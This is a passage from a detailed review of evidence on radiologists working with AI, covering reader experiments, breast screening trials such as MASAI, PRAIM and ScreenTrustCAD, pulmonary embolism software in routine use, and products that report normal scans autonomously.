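Weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more from AI either. Yu and colleagues found a strong correlation between low unaided skill and improvement with AI when they measured both on the same cases, but it disappeared when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can be misleading because a radiologist who happens to do badly on them unaided will look weak, and AI will then appear to have helped when they return to their usual standard.

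Studies that group readers by experience avoid that problem, because luck with a particular set of scans doesn't affect how experienced a reader is. In the Twilt study, non-experts gained about three times as much AUC as experts. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, found a similar pattern among the 17 readers in Singapore who took the 500-woman mammography test. AI assistance raised junior trainees' sensitivity from 56.9 to 61.6 percent and final-year trainees' from 55.4 to 64.1 percent. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5 to 70.5 percent, which could be due to chance. Everyone read without AI first and with it a month later, so practice may explain part of the gain. Even with AI, the trainees' AUCs were 0.86 and 0.88, below the AI's own 0.93 on the same test.

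Most of the radiologists in Yu's study had finished training, and the AI didn't help them on average, which may be why experience didn't predict how much each of them benefited. So it seems safer to expect gains for trainees than to assume that less experienced specialists will benefit more than more experienced ones.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the Agarwal data using all 227 radiologists. He converted each probability into a yes or no at a 50 percent threshold and compared it with the panel's answer. Across the 15 findings, accuracy was 90.09 percent unaided and 90.61 percent with AI, or about one more correct answer in every 190. Many of these findings are uncommon, so a radiologist could score high accuracy on them by always answering no.

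Martin focuses mainly on calibration, or how closely a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 85 percent of the time is well calibrated if their average confidence is 85 percent, and overconfident if it is 95 percent. To avoid the problem that Yu and colleagues described, Martin measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy and calibration on patients other than the one whose result he was analysing.

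Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less from AI. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more, nearly as much as the average gain of 0.52 points. A plausible reason is that radiologists who know when they are unsure also know when to take advice.

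The evidence that better-calibrated radiologists gain more from AI is fairly thin. Martin found no relationship between calibration and gains without also accounting for accuracy. With a different standard measure of calibration, the association could be due to chance, as it could in a subset of 140 radiologists similar to Yu's. An association also doesn't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would make AI more useful to them. And the gains are over unaided reading, not over the AI alone, which Agarwal and colleagues had found more accurate than most of these radiologists for the two findings in their main analysis.

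### Is bad design to blame?

Radiologists may do badly with AI because the collaboration is poorly designed. Software designers could change when the advice appears, explain it, or tell radiologists how good it is. Researchers have tried several of these changes, and so far they have had much more success in getting radiologists with AI to outperform unaided radiologists than to outperform the AI alone.

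Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested reading order, feedback and pooling with the same eight radiologists. The radiologists looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI, with biopsies as the reference standard. In the first experiment, they diagnosed each of 75 patients, then saw the AI's yes-or-no prediction and its outline of any suspicious area, and made a final decision. This order appeals to cautious hospitals because the radiologist forms an independent opinion first.

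At least 30 days later, each radiologist received a summary of how accurate they, the AI, and the two together had been, and had to answer a question about it before continuing. They then read 100 patients' cases, 50 of which they had seen before, with the AI's prediction on screen from the start.

| | AUC, first experiment (own reading first) | AUC, second experiment (feedback, AI first) |
|---|---|---|
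| Unaided radiologist | 0.674 | not tested |
| Majority vote of eight unaided radiologists | 0.721 | not tested |
| AI-assisted radiologist | 0.701 | 0.732 |
| AI alone | 0.730 | 0.790 |
| Majority vote of eight AI-assisted radiologists | 0.771 | 0.783 |

Every answer was yes or no, so these AUCs are averages of sensitivity and specificity.

Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's rarely changed it. On average they disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 patients and changed their minds on fewer than five. When they overruled the AI, they were right 44.4 percent of the time. Giving its advice too little weight, known as underweighting, accounts for the whole gap between the radiologists' average of 50 correct diagnoses and the AI's 52. Reading first also took longer, at a median of 145 seconds per patient compared with 123 for unaided reading. The assisted radiologists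 were more accurate than the unaided ones but did not outperform the AI.

In the second experiment, the radiologists had feedback showing that the AI had been more accurate than they were, and they saw its answer first. They still overruled it on about 22 of the 100 patients and were right on 35.3 percent of those. On the 50 patients who appeared in both experiments, they were no more accurate than the first time, with an AUC of 0.708 compared with 0.711. The time per patient fell to 116 seconds. As in the first experiment, radiologists working with AI outperformed only unaided reading.

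Chen and colleagues changed the feedback and the order together, so one change may have helped while the other hurt. Their feedback was also a single summary of scores. It could lead radiologists to trust the AI more, but it didn't show them which kinds of scan the AI misreads, which they would need to know to override it well. The experiment didn't test feedback after each case, which might help more, and it was too short to show habits changing. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that an expert's early distrust may turn into automation bias as the software becomes familiar.

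In theory, an explanation lets a radiologist check the AI's reasoning and reject bad advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 published cases, each a short description with at least one CT or MRI image. Radiologists worked without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model well behind current ones: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

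AI advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over unaided radiologists. Advice giving a single diagnosis added 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The list was riskier than the single diagnosis. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. When the single diagnosis was wrong, they gave it 25 to 31 percent of the time.

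Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures give that only weak support. Radiologists followed wrong step-by-step advice 30 percent of the time, about as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis with almost no explanation. Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave one diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list and only the top diagnosis counted. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was right. It was not significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though that also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

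The 12.2-point gain is also relative to unaided reading. GPT-4 alone scored 80 percent with step-by-step reasoning, so the assisted group could have outperformed it only if unaided radiologists scored above about 68 percent.

Other experiments found that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists judged lung nodules using a model that could explain its predictions by scoring a nodule's features and showing similar nodules. Both kinds of explanation together helped most when the model was right, but explanations also convinced radiologists of wrong predictions. The 2026 review describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations didn't restore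 it.

In Chen's experiments, only a majority vote among the eight AI-assisted radiologists beat the AI alone. In the first experiment, the vote got 55 of 75 patients right and the AI got 52. A vote among the same radiologists without AI got 51, so both the AI's advice and the voting seem to have contributed. Voting can help because the others can outvote a radiologist who wrongly overrides the AI, while an override that most of them make is more likely to be right.

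The lead of three patients is slim. Chen and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but their test drew samples of 400 from data on only 75 patients, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the second experiment, the vote got 75 of 100 right and the AI got 76. Using eight radiologists per scan would also take far more of them than any hospital could spare. The pathology experiment tried votes among three, five, seven and nine doctors and found, as its title states, that voting improved how appropriately they relied on AI, but this doesn't mean that the votes beat the AI alone.

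The reply about bad design is partly right, because the same radiologists and the same AI can do better under a better arrangement. But where the AI was the stronger reader, the arrangements that beat it did not leave the final decision to one radiologist looking at its output. Chen's first experiment used a vote, and the brain tumour study by Ruffle and colleagues used a formula. Having the radiologist read before seeing the AI's output, showing a summary of past performance and providing explanations all leave the final decision to one radiologist. None of these methods has yet clearly produced radiologists who are right more often than wrong when they override a stronger AI.

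## Prospective trials in breast cancer screening

Researchers enrol people in a prospective study before anyone knows who is ill. In most of these studies, the readings help decide who gets further tests, whereas the readings in a reader experiment don't affect anyone's care. Prospective studies are rare in radiology. Of the 21 that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed, only one was a randomised trial, and it was in mammography.

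### Why breast screening has the strongest evidence

Breast screening suits this research unusually well. Every reading ends in the same decision, whether to recall the woman. European programmes already use two readers for each mammogram, so researchers can replace one with software and still have a radiologist look at every mammogram. Cancer is rare among the women screened, but a national programme can enrol hundreds of thousands, enough to include thousands with cancer.

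Researchers can also find missed cancers, because women return for another mammogram after two or three years and cancer registries record the cancers diagnosed in between, which lets researchers count these interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures showing that screening detected only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers despite double reading.

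In a prospective study, radiologists can also recall a woman whose mammogram only the software flagged and check her for cancer. With stored scans, it is hard to tell whether a recall would have found anything, because women whose mammograms radiologists cleared had no biopsy at the time.

### MASAI: one radiologist for most women, two for a few

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

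In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could switch on marks around suspicious areas once they had finished their own reading. MASAI therefore tested radiologists working with AI, which set the number of readers and assisted them but never cleared a woman by itself.

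Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report 338 cancers detected in the AI group and 262 in the double-reading group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group.

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the double-reading group (about 93 women).

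MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 percent. Researchers choose this design when a new method has some other advantage, such as saving work, and only needs to be about as good. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so the AI arrangement was non-inferior. The range includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

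The trial passed more narrowly than the headline suggests. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, with the same uncertainty, the top of the range would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. It passed because the AI group had somewhat fewer interval cancers, whether because of the AI or by chance.

The evidence on sensitivity is firmer. Gommers and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the double-reading group, with a specificity of 98.5 percent in both. Hernström and colleagues note that the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country with low recall rates.

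The researchers also argue that the results show why radiologists should make the final decision. The AI put 7.2 percent of mammograms in the highest risk category, but radiologists recalled only 2.1 percent of the women. The protocol told radiologists to recall the 1.2 percent that the AI rated most suspicious unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled 38.9 percent of that group. This is weaker evidence against AI alone than it seems, because the researchers chose the cutoff score of 10 to decide who got a second reader, and a hospital using AI alone would set a stricter one for recalls. A better argument for keeping people involved is that 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group were for symptoms that women had reported, which software reading only the images can't take into account.

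### Cancers found early and cancers that would never have mattered

Some cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without noticing them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to surgery or radiotherapy for no benefit. Doctors can't tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, so researchers look for patterns across large groups. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* cites an analysis in which taking part in organised screening reduced deaths from breast cancer by about 20 to 30 percent, but describes the extent of overdiagnosis as still under discussion.

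A more sensitive reader could make overdiagnosis worse. The main concern is in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began and may never do so. MASAI's AI group had 68 of these, compared with 45 in the double-reading group. Hernström and colleagues point out that about half the increase was in high-grade disease, which is likely to become invasive, and that low-grade cases in the ducts did not increase. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the double-reading group.

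*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, says the increase suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That's a reasonable reading, but the trial's totals don't settle the question. Including interval cancers, there were about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, so the surplus of 65 must be a mixture of cancers found early, overdiagnosis and chance. If the AI mostly found cancers early, the double-reading group's total should catch up at the next screening round. If it doesn't, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

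Overdiagnosis also inflates measured sensitivity. Every harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success, while one that screening misses will probably never appear as an interval cancer and so won't count as a miss. Some of MASAI's 6.7-percentage-point gain in sensitivity could therefore come from detecting harmless cancers.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM, a German study, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to read it with AI-supported software from the company Vara. Some of the study's authors worked for Vara.

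Two radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM, and a woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used the AI software. The study therefore compared double reading with and without AI assistance, and it did not test whether AI could replace a reader.

The software tagged the 56.7 percent of mammograms it rated least suspicious as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it provided a "safety net" alert if a radiologist judged the mammogram normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Because it appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgment, the first look was independent of it. Radiologists in the AI group saw the alert on 2,233 mammograms and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

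After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). Recall rates were about the same. The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, so most of the difference comes from the adjustment.

Eisemann and colleagues had good reason to adjust their comparison, because radiologists could see in the list of cases which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those in the AI software first and the rest in their usual program, which concentrated cancers in the comparison group. To correct for this, the researchers gave most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists reading them and the AI's tag. They checked the method with simulations and with a placebo analysis, in which the difference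 between groups nearly vanished, as it should. That makes the result believable, though less secure than MASAI's randomised comparison.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in this study. Detection of in situ cancer in the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, which accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to see whether interval cancers fell.

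The PRAIM researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15 percent lower. This result is directly relevant to autonomous triage, for which Vara later won European approval, based partly on PRAIM.

The calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged mammograms, and radiologists who see a normal tag may look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group (2.3 per 10,000). This difference proves little, because the numbers are small and radiologists chose which mammograms went into each group, but it would be expected if the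 tag made radiologists miss cancers. Only interval cancers can show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. Even the higher rate is only about one cancer in 4,300 tagged mammograms.

### ScreenTrustCAD: four ways of reading the same mammograms

ScreenTrustCAD, at a hospital in Stockholm, is the only one of these live studies with results for something close to AI alone. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each read the women's mammograms without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it, using the AI's output, and decided whether to recall the woman.

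Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to that discussion and what happened to them.

| First reading by | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
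| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

The study set its non-inferiority margin at a 15 percent drop in cancers found. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), well within that margin. It also led to 47 percent fewer recalls.

The AI cleared about 94 percent of the women and sent the rest to two radiologists, who decided on all 861 recalls, so this was a form of autonomous triage rather than AI alone. If the hospital had recalled everyone the AI flagged, it would have recalled 2,916 women without a cancer diagnosis, more than twice as many as under double reading. A stricter threshold would have lowered that number but probably missed more cancers. The researchers had set the threshold for an AI working with one radiologist.

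The result has a weakness even as evidence for autonomous triage. The radiologists in the discussion knew when two colleagues had already looked at a mammogram and seen nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss findings that only the AI had flagged. That would make the AI look worse at finding cancers than it is, and the AI-only arrangement look better at avoiding recalls. In a real AI-only programme, no colleague would have looked first, so radiologists might recall more women.

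The table leaves out cancers that no reader flagged. Women whom all three readers cleared had no further tests, so the study couldn't measure what share of all cancers any arrangement found. This doesn't bias the comparison, because a cancer that all three missed counts equally against every arrangement. A cancer that the AI flagged but the discussion dismissed would count in the AI's favour if it surfaced later, and Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for such cases.

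Following these women can't show how interval cancers would differ between the arrangements, though, because the 23 cancers that the radiologists found and the AI missed were treated. If the AI had been the only first reader, some of those cancers might have become dangerous before the next screening, while others might have caused no harm by then.

One radiologist working with the AI found more cancers than either the AI alone or two radiologists, so the human and the AI complemented each other in detecting cancer in real patients. Adding the radiologist to the AI led to 15 more cancers being found, but also to 680 more recalls of women without cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. Even ignoring the cost of the radiologist's time, a programme would therefore benefit from adding one only if it considered a missed cancer worse than about 45 needless recalls. By contrast, adding the AI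 to two radiologists led to 19 more cancers being found and 68 more needless recalls, although the nudge towards dismissing the AI's findings probably reduced the number of recalls.

The hospital later replaced one of its two readers with AI, according to an Imaging Technology News report based on Lunit's announcement. It therefore kept a radiologist on every mammogram, working with AI.

### The NHS evaluation: stored mammograms and a silent run

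In March 2026, researchers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) published tests of a Google system. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, puts the total at 175,000 women, apparently by adding the 125,000 in one paper to the 50,000 in another. The two groups probably overlap, since both papers drew 25,000 women from each of two London centres and ended up with almost identical counts.

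The first paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), compared AI alone with the radiologist or other specialist who had read each mammogram first. It used stored mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Of the 125,000 women, 115,973 met the study's criteria. The researchers counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening, so every reader's sensitivity looks low. Sensitivity was 54.1 percent for the AI and 43.7 percent for the first reader, while specificity was 94.3 percent for the AI and 95.2 percent for the first reader.

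The AI also flagged 25 percent of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the exact spot in only 58 percent of those cases, so it may have flagged some of the women by chance. On women's first mammograms, which have no earlier image for comparison, the AI recalled 7.1 percent of women and the first reader recalled 11.8 percent.

The non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points was strict for sensitivity but very loose for specificity. A 5-point drop in specificity would mean about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women, in a programme that recalls about 40 per 1,000 in total.

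Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI live at 12 London sites on 9,266 women without letting it affect their care. With thresholds based on older mammograms, it would have recalled 11.3 percent of women in one service and 12.3 percent in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7 and 10 percent. The AI still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for cancers found at screening, but the mix of machines and women had changed, so a given score no longer meant the same thing. If the AI had been deciding alone, it would have recalled two to three times as many women as a human reader until someone noticed the problem.

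In the second paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI and asked 22 specialists, working in pairs, to arbitrate the cases that needed it. They used stored mammograms from 50,000 women, 45,602 of whom met the criteria. One human reader plus AI had a sensitivity of 49.2 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent, compared with 48.0 and 96.5 percent for two human readers. Both results met the 5-point margin. Human reading time fell by an estimated 40 percent, even though more cases needed arbitration.

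Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4 percent of the women with interval cancers. After it, only 8.8 percent were still marked for recall, close to the 5.9 percent under two human readers. In all, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls and 2,307 recalls of healthy women, or about 25 healthy women for every cancer they dismissed.

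This looks like the underweighting seen in reader experiments, but some of it was justified. In 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers whose location the researchers knew, the AI had marked only the wrong place. Arbitrators could also see earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Radiologists also dismissed most AI flags in the live GEMINI study, where they checked 1,345 extra women whom an AI had flagged, recalled 55 and found 11 more cancers. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, they dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at earlier mammograms.

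### A trial that would settle the question

MASAI and PRAIM found benefits when radiologists worked with AI, but neither had a group in which AI read alone. ScreenTrustCAD and the NHS evaluation suggest that AI alone could do well, although AI did not decide women's care on its own in either study.

A decisive trial would randomly assign women to AI alone or to the best available team of radiologists and AI, which should use an arrangement like MASAI's. In the AI-alone group, the software's score would decide who is recalled, with no radiologist looking at the mammogram first. Comparing AI alone with unaided double reading would show whether it could replace today's usual practice, but not whether it performs as well as radiologists working with AI. A third group could use ScreenTrustCAD's form of autonomous triage, since radiologists' greatest contribution in that trial was to cut unnecessary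 recalls.

Some details would need settling first:

- Each site would need a silent run to set the AI's threshold, ideally so that both groups recall about the same share of women. Otherwise one group might find more cancers just by recalling more people.
- Women who report a lump would need a recall whatever the software's score.
- Radiologists would have to read the mammograms that the software can't. Warren and colleagues excluded 8.7 percent of women for reasons such as breast implants or extra images.

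The main outcome should be interval cancers, as in MASAI, but follow-up should run through the next screening round. Fewer advanced cancers at that round would suggest that the extra cancers found earlier were worth finding. If screening detected more cancers in one group at first and the other group's total never caught up, overdiagnosis would be the likely reason.

Such a trial would have to be very large. If AI alone and the team are equally good, a trial with MASAI's interval cancer rates would need roughly 550,000 women to have an 80 percent chance of showing that AI alone's interval cancer rate is less than 20 percent higher than the team's. A 10 percent margin would take about 2 million. The smaller number is realistic, since PRAIM enrolled 461,818 women at 12 sites in about 20 months. A country that screens every three years, as Britain does, would need fewer women because more cancers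 appear between rounds.

Other large trials are coming. Hernström and colleagues mention a randomised trial with a different reading strategy (NCT06032390), and Warren and colleagues mention Britain's EDITH trial. Neither paper describes a group in which AI alone decides. Without such a group, a trial could show which combination of radiologists and AI works best, but not whether AI alone would do as well.

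## Evidence from AI in routine use, including AI that reports without a radiologist

Hospitals have used AI on real patients for years, and their records cover more scans and longer periods than any reader experiment. But when the radiologist and the AI disagreed, usually nobody checked who was right. Two companies have European approval for software that reports some normal scans without a radiologist.

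### AI for blood clots in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When doctors suspect one, they order a CT scan with contrast dye, and a radiologist looks through hundreds of images for dark gaps in the bright vessels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 of these scans, which 389 radiologists signed at one US academic health system between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites began using an FDA-cleared AI product between August 2019 and July 2022. For each scan, the product gives a yes or no on whether there is an embolism. A yes moves the scan to the top of the queue and triggers an orange alert with a heatmap. The radiologist still makes the final decision, so this is AI-assisted reading.

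The AI and the radiologists agreed on 96.7 percent of scans, a figure inflated by the roughly 90 percent of scans that show no clot. The average radiologist rejected 16 percent of the AI's positive findings and diagnosed a clot on 3 percent of the scans the AI had called negative. Radiologists rejected about 30 percent of positive findings in the first year and 12 percent by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They overrode 2 to 3 percent of negative findings throughout.

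Each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month, up from 5.3 to 10.4. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI may have improved the workflow, though they also mention staffing and rising demand, which seem at least as likely. Ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work, and the study doesn't include the rest. The number of radiologists signing these scans fell from 309 before the AI to 187 after it, so fewer people may have been sharing the same kind of work. The AI can't have saved much time by reordering the queue, because for the typical radiologist 99.7 percent of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan.

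The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true of deaths within a year of the scan (11.7 percent before the AI and 11.8 percent after it). Deaths within 30 days, however, rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent, too large a difference to put down to chance. The AI may not have caused this rise, since the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56 to 75 percent and the COVID-19 pandemic began a few months after the first sites installed the software. But with so much else changing, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI was safe.

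### Learning or growing deference

Radiologists may have rejected fewer of the AI's findings because they learned when it was right. They may also have stopped checking its alerts carefully, which is called automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals and the fear of lawsuits may push radiologists to agree with the AI. The vendor also improved the interface during the study, and new sites joined, so some of the fall in rejections may have little to do with radiologists' judgement.

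The rejection rate can't show whether radiologists are learning or deferring to the AI. For example, suppose the AI flags 1,000 scans a year, of which 850 show a clot and 150 are false alarms. Radiologists reject 300 flags in the first year and 120 in the second.

| | False alarms rejected, of 150 | Real clots rejected, of 850 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 140 | 160 | 170 |
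| Second year, if they learned | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| Second year, if they deferred | 56 | 64 | 158 |

The rejection rate in the second year is 12 percent whether radiologists learned or deferred. Those who learned now make almost no mistakes on flagged scans. Those who deferred accept 94 of the 150 false alarms, up from 10. They still make slightly fewer mistakes than in the first year, because the AI is right 85 percent of the time and agreeing with it more often reduces their total errors. A falling error rate therefore wouldn't rule out deference.

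To tell the two apart, a hospital would need experts to re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without knowing the AI's or the original radiologist's conclusions. The sample must include the flags that radiologists accepted, since accepted false alarms are the clearest sign of deference. The hospital could also hide the AI's output on a random share of scans to see whether radiologists' own reading had worsened. A software update that made the AI less accurate would also help, because attentive radiologists should start rejecting more of its findings.

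The study's follow-up scans are weak evidence of whether the AI or the radiologist was right when they disagreed about the first scan. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose first scan the AI had flagged and the radiologist had cleared, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 30.8 percent of second scans showed a clot and 65.4 percent did not. Those percentages imply only about 26 patients. A clot on the second scan may also be new, and one missed on the first scan may have dissolved by the second.

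The AI flagged about 10.7 percent of scans, so accepting an extra 18 percent of its flags should have raised the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot by almost 2 percentage points if nothing else had changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no clear change in that share, but monthly rates ranged between 7 and 14 percent, so they could have missed a rise of that size. The AI may also have raised fewer false alarms over time, in which case radiologists would have rejected fewer flags without changing their behaviour.

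Radiologists also changed in different ways. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20 percent to zero. Among the radiologists who disagreed most with the AI (the 95th percentile each year), it fell from about 65 to 30 percent by the second year, then rose to about 50 percent by the fifth. Radiologists could look at the AI's evidence by moving the cursor over an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91 percent of the AI's positive findings, compared with 81 percent for those who did so for 8 percent or 45 percent of alerts. The 8 percent group may have been ignoring the AI and the 45 percent group may have been checking it closely, even though both agreed with it equally often.

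Some evidence suggests radiologists are usually right when they reject a flag. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, researchers at one NHS trust ran AI on scans that radiologists had already reported, and two lead radiologists judged the disagreements without knowing who had written the report. The AI was right on 11.5 percent of the disputed embolism findings. If the American radiologists' disputes were similar, most of their early rejections were correct and the later fall in rejections is bad news. But the NHS study used different software, and the original radiologists hadn't seen its output.

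*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found an even more lopsided result in 650 examinations from clinical practice. The AI and the radiologists' reports fully agreed on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in only 104. A thoracic radiologist reviewed the other 546 and sided with the original report in all but two. A single reviewer who shares the radiologists' habits probably favours them somewhat, but that bias can hardly explain a split of 544 to 2. Software can beat radiologists at scoring nodules in a test and still be a poor replacement for their reports.

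### Products that report normal scans by themselves

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in March 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European approval for autonomous triage of mammograms in organised screening programmes, but the approval does not cover women with symptoms.

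Both products issue the report for any scan they class as clearly normal and pass the rest to a radiologist. They never diagnose disease on their own, so they can harm patients only by clearing someone who is ill.

The results then depend on the cutoff for "clearly normal". A developer can set it by sorting past scans with known outcomes by the AI's score, then raising the cutoff from the bottom until disease becomes too common among the scans below it. A higher cutoff saves more work but misses more disease.

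*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the 70 percent of Norwegian mammograms with the lowest AI scores included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.8 percent. A programme that let AI clear all of these mammograms would have spared radiologists from reading about 712,000 of them but missed those 107 cancers at screening. A stricter cutoff could have kept some of those detections.

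There is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that a normal X-ray for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may look different from one for a healthy young person. Software will clear more scans if its developer counts harmless age-related changes as normal. They also note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal, but software that reads only the image doesn't have this history.

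Oxipit describes three stages for introducing ChestLink. First, the company runs the software on up to a couple of years of the hospital's old X-rays and reports to estimate how many X-rays it could clear with high certainty and to review possible misses one by one. Next, the software runs in the background while radiologists report every X-ray, and company and hospital staff examine each mismatch. Finally, ChestLink starts issuing reports, with periodic audits. Before the approval, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision in pilots, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*.

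### How many scans the software clears

Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15 to 40 percent of daily reporting. Tests in which the software's answer didn't affect patients' care give a lower range.

| Setting | Software | Share of normal X-rays cleared | Correctly cleared, as a share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the Copenhagen region | ChestLink | 28% | 8% |
| UK inpatients and outpatients | ChestLink | 26.5% | 12% |
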